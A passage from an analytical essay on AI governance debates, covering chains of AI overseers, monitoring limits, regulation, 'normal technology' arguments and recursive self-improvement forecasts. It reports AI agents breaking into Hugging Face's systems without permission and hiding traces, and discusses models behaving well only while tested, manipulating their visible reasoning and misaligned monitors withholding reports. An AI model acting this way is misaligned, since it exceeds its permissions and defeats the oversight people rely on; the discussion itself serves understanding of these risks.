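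All this gets harder as models become more capable than the people who judge them, so the last part of the plan is to use each generation of AI to help align the next. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on scalable oversight, traces the idea to 2018, when Jan Leike and colleagues proposed using trained models to give feedback to more capable ones. OpenAI adopted a version of it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), in which AI would first help people evaluate complex models and later devise better alignment techniques. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki wants it to work on alignment, partly because he doubts that people will soon find a satisfactory theory of how models behave in new situations without help from more powerful AI. Shah and colleagues are more cautious, and see automation as a way to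 speed up alignment research rather than its main aim.

### Twenty handovers

Suppose that an aligned AI helps train and check its successor, which does the same for the next one, and so on. Each step is a handover. The numbers here are invented to show how the reasoning works. If each handover preserves alignment with a probability of 98%, and the handovers are independent, the chance that twenty in a row all preserve it is:

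0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Over twenty handovers, a method that works 49 times out of 50 still has a one in three chance of ending with a misaligned AI. For a 99% chance of ending with an aligned one, each handover would have to work about 99.95% of the time.

That calculation assumes that nobody notices a failure. Now suppose that developers detect a share *d* of the failures and correct every one they detect. Only the undetected failures carry over to the next generation, and the chance of success becomes:

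(1 − 0.02 × (1 − *d*))²⁰

| Share of failures detected and corrected | Chance that alignment survives twenty handovers |
|---|---|
| none | 67% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.6% |

Catching nine failures in ten has the same effect as making failures ten times rarer. This is why the companies put so much work into testing and monitoring, and why a critic cannot dismiss their plan just by multiplying probabilities.

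The handovers would probably not be independent, though. If the same method either works every time or never works, they all succeed or all fail, and the chance that all succeed could be as high as 98%. But handovers may get harder as the models get smarter. If the first ten each work 99% of the time and the last ten each work only 90% of the time, the chance that all succeed, without detection, falls to 32%. A misaligned AI that goes undetected would also help check its successor. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor might itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees, so one missed failure could make the next much harder to catch.

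Critics doubt that developers could catch close to nine in ten failures. A misaligned model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test is over, and Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon is much more aware of being tested than its predecessor. Reading a model's reasoning may not help for much longer either. Pachocki, who is not one of these critics, writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

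Some evidence comes from experiments in which weaker AI oversees stronger AI. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), earlier work found that this can succeed in some conditions but fails when the gap in ability is too large. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied four games between an overseer and a stronger AI. They used the results to estimate the success rate of a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the trusted model. The total gap was 400 Elo points, which in chess means that the stronger player expects to score about 91%. They calculated that the chain would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% in a game about backdoors in computer code. Success rates were lower still with stronger systems.

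If developers caught only 10% of failed handovers, alignment would survive all twenty handovers about 70% of the time, hardly better than with no detection. That detection rate is too low for obvious failures, because the overseers in these games faced an opponent that was trying to beat them. It may be about right when a model hides its goals, and those failures are the most important to catch.

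The plan's supporters mostly reply that they need more time. Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, acknowledged in September that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

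### The case for full speed

Supporters of the full-speed view think new limits would do more harm than good. Amodei disagrees with them about the limits, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives one of the best accounts of the benefits. He writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about medicine, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of many people whom AI could have saved. President Trump stresses growth. In September he predicted that AI and data centres would drive more economic development than oil or the internet, as The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports.

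Supporters of building at full speed also warn that a rival state could get there first. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the White House on September 29, according to IANS, adding that there would probably be no second place. In November he told CBS that China "has no guardrails" and would have the technology if America did not, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. If he is right, American restraint would leave superintelligence to China rather than prevent it. Pachocki thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to protect computer systems from other AI, though he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness.

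Someone who accepts all this might still want safety rules. Trump answered in September that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a better argument in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes. He pointed out that a company whose product enables a truly damaging cyberattack faces enormous liability, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He wrote that after the Hugging Face incident, it was simply good business to give up some raw power for reliability.

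The argument that liability will make companies careful is persuasive for ordinary accidents. But courts award damages only after the harm, and an extinction would leave nobody to sue. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to avoid a disaster that kills a hundred million people than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

Trump's position became less clear during the autumn. On September 14 he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement under which companies promise internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. In November he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Then, on November 19, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States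 opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". In that version he opposes only international control, which leaves room for the strict American laws that opposing "robust" regulation would rule out.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them against its competitors. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The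 Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that approval would take years and China would win.

The charge has some economic basis, because an audit costs much the same whether a company is large or small. A $10 million bill, for example, would be trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for a startup with $20 million. Malone News describes a precedent from 1906, when Chicago's big meatpackers supported federal inspection. Taxpayers funded the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the new requirements. Townhall cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in forty years.

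The airline example is weaker than it looks. The board controlled routes and fares, and when Congress took those powers away, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went on regulating safety. Shah and colleagues cite research which found that the change brought large economic benefits without making flying more dangerous. Amodei wants a regulator like the FAA, so airline history supports his case at least as much as it supports his critics'.

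Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has argued for thresholds that protect startups, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, includes them. The bill's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Amuse on X still worries that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay everyone who needs one. Townhall thinks Meta, whose freely available models are about four months behind the best closed ones, is the competitor with the most to lose. But Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could afford an expensive audit.

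Trump and Sacks also seem to disagree about what regulation would do. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules because they would protect it. The same rules could not do both, although a strict law might bankrupt AI companies and a mild one might protect Anthropic.

### Where the two views part

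Both sides reject a halt, and both want democracies, or at least the United States, to stay ahead. Sacks doesn't object to slowing down. In September he told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down, since their companies dominate the frontier and need nobody's permission. The two sides disagree about whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop it. Sacks would rely on the companies' own interests and existing law. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wants outside experts to test every model above a certain scale and the government to have the power to block a release.

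Sacks is right that a company can always hold back a model it thinks is dangerous. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. But if competitors are only about four months behind, a company that stops for longer than that loses its lead to one that keeps going. The leading companies could agree to slow down together, but such an agreement might break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved. Sacks calls this asking for permission to form a cartel, yet in the same post he tells the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is to agree not to build it. It is hard to see how they could safely do that without the legal protection he opposes.

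### Companies judging their own safety

Critics on the left have nearly the opposite complaint to Sacks's, that the companies want too little regulation. They also think nobody should trust a developer to judge its own safety when it stands to make a fortune. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but that leaves the decision to Anthropic.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, by contrast, had said that safety concerns would keep OpenAI from going public in 2026. Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside Anthropic would stay independent. If they earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn, they will eventually apply for engineering jobs, and if they earn as much, someone with a stake in the company will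 probably be paying them. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they oversee, but they have the government and the threat of heavy fines behind them. Karpf thinks the arrangement at Anthropic is more like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

Amodei replies that he wants binding rules rather than trust. Under his proposals, a company could not release a dangerous model just because its own staff approved it. This is a good but limited answer to Karpf, since a rule can be sound even if the person proposing it would profit from it. It also helps that some of the most damaging evidence comes from the companies themselves. Pachocki had no commercial reason to announce that OpenAI is getting worse at monitoring its models.

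The companies' lobbying is harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but said in a post reprinted by Common Dreams that readers should judge Anthropic by its actions. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. To test Anthropic's sincerity, Bullock suggests writing the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it. The New Republic reports that Trump also has money at stake, having spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies that profit from AI.

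## The case for governing present-day AI first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not organise AI policy around superintelligence at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They still expect this "normal" technology to transform the economy, but over decades, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. They worry most about dangers such as discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of wealth, which come from people and companies using AI for their own ends. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission.

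### Power rather than intelligence

People today can change the planet's climate, although their brains are much like their distant ancestors' brains. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that people get their power from technology rather than raw intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system's growing abilities may give it power, and that this power may lead to a loss of control. MIRI expects a sufficiently capable AI to gain power whatever people do, so it thinks safety depends on the AI's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring much power.

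Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from older kinds of engineering. Auditors can test a system before it goes into use and periodically afterwards. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker halts it when it crosses a set limit, as stock exchanges have done with trading since the Flash Crash of 2010. Under the rule of least privilege, a system gets only the access it needs for its task. For example, an AI that drafts a hospital's letters does not need permission to change prescriptions. They do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them.

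They would handle misuse in much the same way. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so they trust email filters, browser warnings and staff training more than models that refuse requests.

Companies will be tempted to give AI more power because that makes it more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that carelessness is nonetheless often bad for business, and give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and leads on safety. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But it is easy to blame a car for a crash, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that market pressure did not make social media companies careful, partly because it is so hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed anyone.

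A superintelligence might also persuade people to give it power. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives quickly, objects that evolution had no reason to push these human abilities to their limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that human ability depends on tools, including AI, as well as biology. This is a good answer for a team of forecasters with the right software, but it is less convincing about persuasion, because the person a chatbot is trying to persuade may be tired and alone.

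### What the 2026 break-ins changed

An AI that can break into computers does not need anyone to give it power. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies are still developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

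Their view of control has changed too. In the 2025 guide they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. They now write that control is not a solved problem and that companies will need better methods as agents improve. They still think extra money from companies would do more good spent on control than on alignment. They also think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

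If they are right about that, one of the richest AI companies in the world had a way to prevent the break-in and didn't use it. That strengthens their case for regulation but weakens their earlier hope that market forces would usually be enough. They want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how companies are run as a way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

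### Risks that may be zero

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, so the 2% reflected only how imprecise the measurements were, and further measurements settled the question. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation is unlikely to settle the question, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet.

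Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which research could resolve, from stochastic uncertainty, which is about how chance events will turn out. They call a risk "speculative" if there is epistemic uncertainty about whether it is zero. They put catastrophic misalignment in this category because it depends on assumptions that may not hold for the AI people actually build.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the old thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and seizes the world's resources to do it. They point out that an AI would have to prove itself on small jobs before anyone gave it large ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips quickly tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI could still get the large jobs by behaving well on the small ones for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as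 an engineering problem, and expect AI to help people detect it.

A risk can be "speculative" under their definition without being unlikely. An unresolved risk can also justify precautions, especially if certainty may come too late. Suppose an asteroid has a 2% chance of hitting and would do $1 trillion of damage if it hits. A government should then be willing to spend up to $20 billion on a sure way to divert it, even though it will probably miss.

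Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can do this calculation for AI. Like the Cosmos Institute, they think estimates of the risk have no sound basis, and they note that forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. If the chance could be anything from 0.01% to 10%, the same trillion-dollar loss would justify spending anything from $100 million to $100 billion, a range too wide to be much help in setting a budget.

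This is a fair complaint about budgets, but it matters less when everyone's life is at stake, because even a 0.01% chance would be alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing what they see as the median outcome, whereas people who fear extinction are often worried about a much less likely one.

Their better reply is that precautions can backfire. Buying fire insurance doesn't usually make a fire more likely, but confining powerful AI to a few companies might increase the risk of some disasters. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

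### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Nonproliferation could mean requiring licences to build powerful models, restricting chip exports, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would fail. The methods for training AI are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. If governments succeeded, many businesses would rely on the same few models, and one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. Only the staff of a few companies would be able to study the most advanced models closely.

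Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not normal. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. In their view, the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. They mention the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

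Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Inspectors could limit their spread partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck for AI and think rivals can match the best models within months. Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that advanced chips are the bottleneck, since their treaty depends on tracking those chips.

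To build resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor want measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic biology, security tests for schools and hospitals, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty on companies to report failures. Most of these would help however AI develops. But they admit that open models and greater competition, which they also favour, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

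Resilience also takes a great deal of work. Microsoft's November 2026 security release fixed 1,235 software flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), and AI accounts for most of the general increase in flaws found. Finding flaws helps defenders, but someone still has to test and install every fix, and a rushed fix can break the system it was meant to protect. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI tends to favour defenders over attackers in cybersecurity. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that better AI agents would upset that balance, and called for urgent action.

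They have a believable explanation for why governments have done so little about resilience. Resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies by decree. But this is also a problem for their proposal, because a government that is bad at ordinary policymaking will probably be bad at resilience too.

### The argument that superintelligence is a distraction

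Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the social effects of AI, also want attention on present-day systems, but for different reasons. With Angelina McMillan-Major, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. When a 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the largest models, the four replied that AI was already doing harm because of choices made by people and companies. They pointed to worker exploitation, data theft, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, similarly argues that companies use the promise of AGI to put off questions about what their products do now.

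Building present-day AI has involved exploiting workers. *Time* reported in 2023 that an OpenAI contractor had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of child abuse and torture, so that a model could learn to filter them out.

The argument became prominent again in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* describes superintelligence as the ultimate "accountability sink", because talk about what AI might decide to do displaces talk about what its makers are choosing to do. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that panic about rogue machines and utopian hype both rest on broken metaphors that derail policy. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender complains about "how expertise is being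 constructed in this news cycle", saying that critics are either ignored or treated as token sceptics.

Critics are right to ask who gains from a prediction, but knowing who gains doesn't show whether the prediction is true. Some of the people making it also seem to have little to gain. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up a job at a company that was about to go public. The claim that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from other problems is more useful, because researchers can test it.

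Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on any of this. They want AI to spread widely through the economy, which many of the other critics would regard as a threat. In a talk called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, objects even to their description of AI.

### Three cases of harm

Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but when researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to the tool's use of whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the tool had partly learned to detect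 diagnoses they had already made. That information was missing for the patients who most needed the tool, because nobody had yet noticed that they were ill.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the sickest patients but had trained it to predict who would cost the most. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

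In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and drove many of them into debt. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that a self-learning program helped choose which claims officials examined and gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship. The program was only partly to blame, since officials demanded full repayment over small mistakes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

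None of these systems was a general-purpose model, and none needed advanced capabilities to do harm. In both medical cases, outsiders found the fault by comparing the program's output with what had happened to patients, which is good evidence for the audits Narayanan and Kapoor want. The cases show that governments should regulate present-day AI, but not that this should come before work on superintelligence.

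### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms could contribute to an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society. Surveillance, manipulation and cyberattacks might damage trust and government so badly that society collapses permanently after a shock it would otherwise have survived. If she is right, protecting elections and hospital computers would also help prevent an existential catastrophe.

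Narayanan and Kapoor think their concerns are close to hers but differ in two ways. Her account still relies largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the current path of capitalism, in which companies can do great damage just by pursuing profit. They also think that accumulated harms, although extremely serious, are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Their case for dealing with these harms therefore does not depend on a link with extinction.

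### When there is no recovery

Resilience is partly the capacity to recover. A country can repair its power grid after a cyberattack and defend it better next time, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would get a second try with a superintelligence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's rebuttal, Alexander also disputes that people can make AI safe by controlling it without aligning it.

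Narayanan and Kapoor avoid part of this objection by limiting how far ahead they look. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's, say they do not know what comes after it, and expect to predict further ahead once that world arrives. That is sensible if the next stage takes decades, but if it took months, governments would have little time to act on what they learned.

They have also accepted some precautions. In November 2025 they and contributors to *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems by itself, and that governments should watch for secret recursive self-improvement. They would have little reason to ask for that monitoring if they thought society could always recover.

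Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply to the objection is what they call the continuity hypothesis. Like Barnett and colleagues, they expect dangerous behaviour to appear while AI is still too weak to do serious damage. They think the incidents of 2026 support this, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce.

The outcry will protect people only if companies change what they do, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether companies will. The incidents are also weaker evidence than they look, because people know only about the ones that agents failed to hide.

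## How soon superintelligence could arrive and how sudden it would be

Whether governments can leave superintelligence until later depends on how soon and how suddenly it arrives. If it is decades away and arrives gradually, governing present-day AI first has little downside, because governments will have time to watch each step and respond. If it arrives suddenly in the next few years, a government that spends those years on loan-scoring programs and chatbots may run out of time to address superintelligence.

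How soon superintelligence arrives is a separate question from how suddenly it arrives. AI might not match a good researcher until 2050 but then far surpass everyone within months, leaving almost no time to act. Superintelligence might also arrive within five years, in steps small enough for people to find and fix the faults in each one. How sudden it is depends largely on whether AI that does AI research keeps speeding up its own improvement.

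### A model of self-improvement

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A therefore doubled about every nine months, mostly through the work of human researchers.

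Now suppose that AI does the research. As A rises, the AI researchers get better, which speeds up progress, but the easy improvements run out, which slows it down. If *a* measures the return on research effort and *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, then

growth rate of A = k × Aᵃ⁻ᵇ

where k is a constant. Each doubling of A changes the growth rate by a factor of 2ᵃ⁻ᵇ. Progress therefore accelerates if *a* exceeds *b* and slows down if *b* exceeds *a*. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first one takes 12 months.

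| Doubling | a − b = 0.5 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |

When *a* − *b* is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and even infinitely many of them take only

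12 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

In the model, *A* becomes infinite after 41 months. No real quantity can do that, so something the model omits must stop the growth earlier, and the important question is how capable AI has become by then. If *a* − *b* is −0.5 instead, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and *A* has grown only about sixfold after 41 months.

The size of *a* − *b* matters as well as its sign. If it is 0.1, the model still reaches infinity, but only after about 15 years. Five years in, a doubling still takes about eight months, so self-accelerating progress can still leave governments a good deal of time.

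In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this does not follow, because even fully automated research would slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research.

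They also estimate how close AI is to the threshold, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The gains that AI engineers report since coding agents came out imply an increase of about 9% per point, so *a* is still below *b* on this estimate, although Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. People are not very good at judging their own productivity, so the true figure could be well above or below 9%.

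### The shortage of computing power

The simple model's most important omission is the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes chips and time. If half of a project's time goes on thinking and programming and the other half on waiting for experiments, an AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the project's speed. Data could also run short, and so could the chips that run the AI researchers. Because of these limits, *a* and *b* may change along the way, and progress could accelerate for a year or two and then stop accelerating.

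Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments, an ability called research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability with eight new research tasks, such as improving a model's training data. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use one chip for 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline for the models. A model that needed half as much computing time as the best expert to reach the same score counted as having twice that expert's taste.

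Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 times the expert level, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Among the leading models, this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores have improved less dramatically. If we ignore how quickly a model got its result, performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models have rapidly become more efficient at reaching results that experts can reach, but they are not surpassing those results at the same accelerating rate.

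Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. None contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the human submissions did either. The best human researchers were better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

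Real research also rarely has a clear scoring rule. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the rule in four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The experts could see the rule, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the model.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if taste improves as quickly in real laboratories as it did in these tests, it could push AI research past Cunningham and colleagues' threshold under most of their assumptions. But this requires that AI direct every experiment and that no research money go to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the acceleration would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and it would not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

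### What is happening inside the companies

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

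The estimate depends quite heavily on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could show competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but outsiders cannot check the result without the evidence.

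As of August, the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. This finding and the finding that progress is accelerating could both be right. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is much easier to see when the data include unreleased Anthropic models.

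Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Yet progress has only doubled. The employees may be overestimating, or AI may be speeding up work that was not holding progress back. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but its staff changed their minds several times as they learned more and are not confident.

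Even a true doubling of the pace would not show that *a* exceeds *b*, because in the model only the software improves. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, but AI companies are also spending far more on running AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Some of the industry's acceleration may come simply from using more AI, and money and chips limit that kind of growth.

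OpenAI's agents are also far from replacing its researchers. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks they could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

### Work that a computer can check

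On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

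This shows that AI can do more than routine intellectual work, but mathematics suits it unusually well. A model can practise on a huge number of problems, and a computer can check each answer. Training a model to choose good research questions is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good.

METR's latest tests suggest that this difference matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks that depend more on judgment than METR's earlier ones did. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

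A computer can check some parts of AI research, such as whether code runs and whether a benchmark score went up, but not whether the benchmark was worth improving on. METR's best-known chart, which tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, relies mostly on work a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the chart therefore exaggerates what AI can do. He finds that agents inside OpenAI and Google manage much shorter tasks than the chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. His data have the advantage of coming from ordinary work at the companies, but they don't cover Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

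### When forecasters expect it

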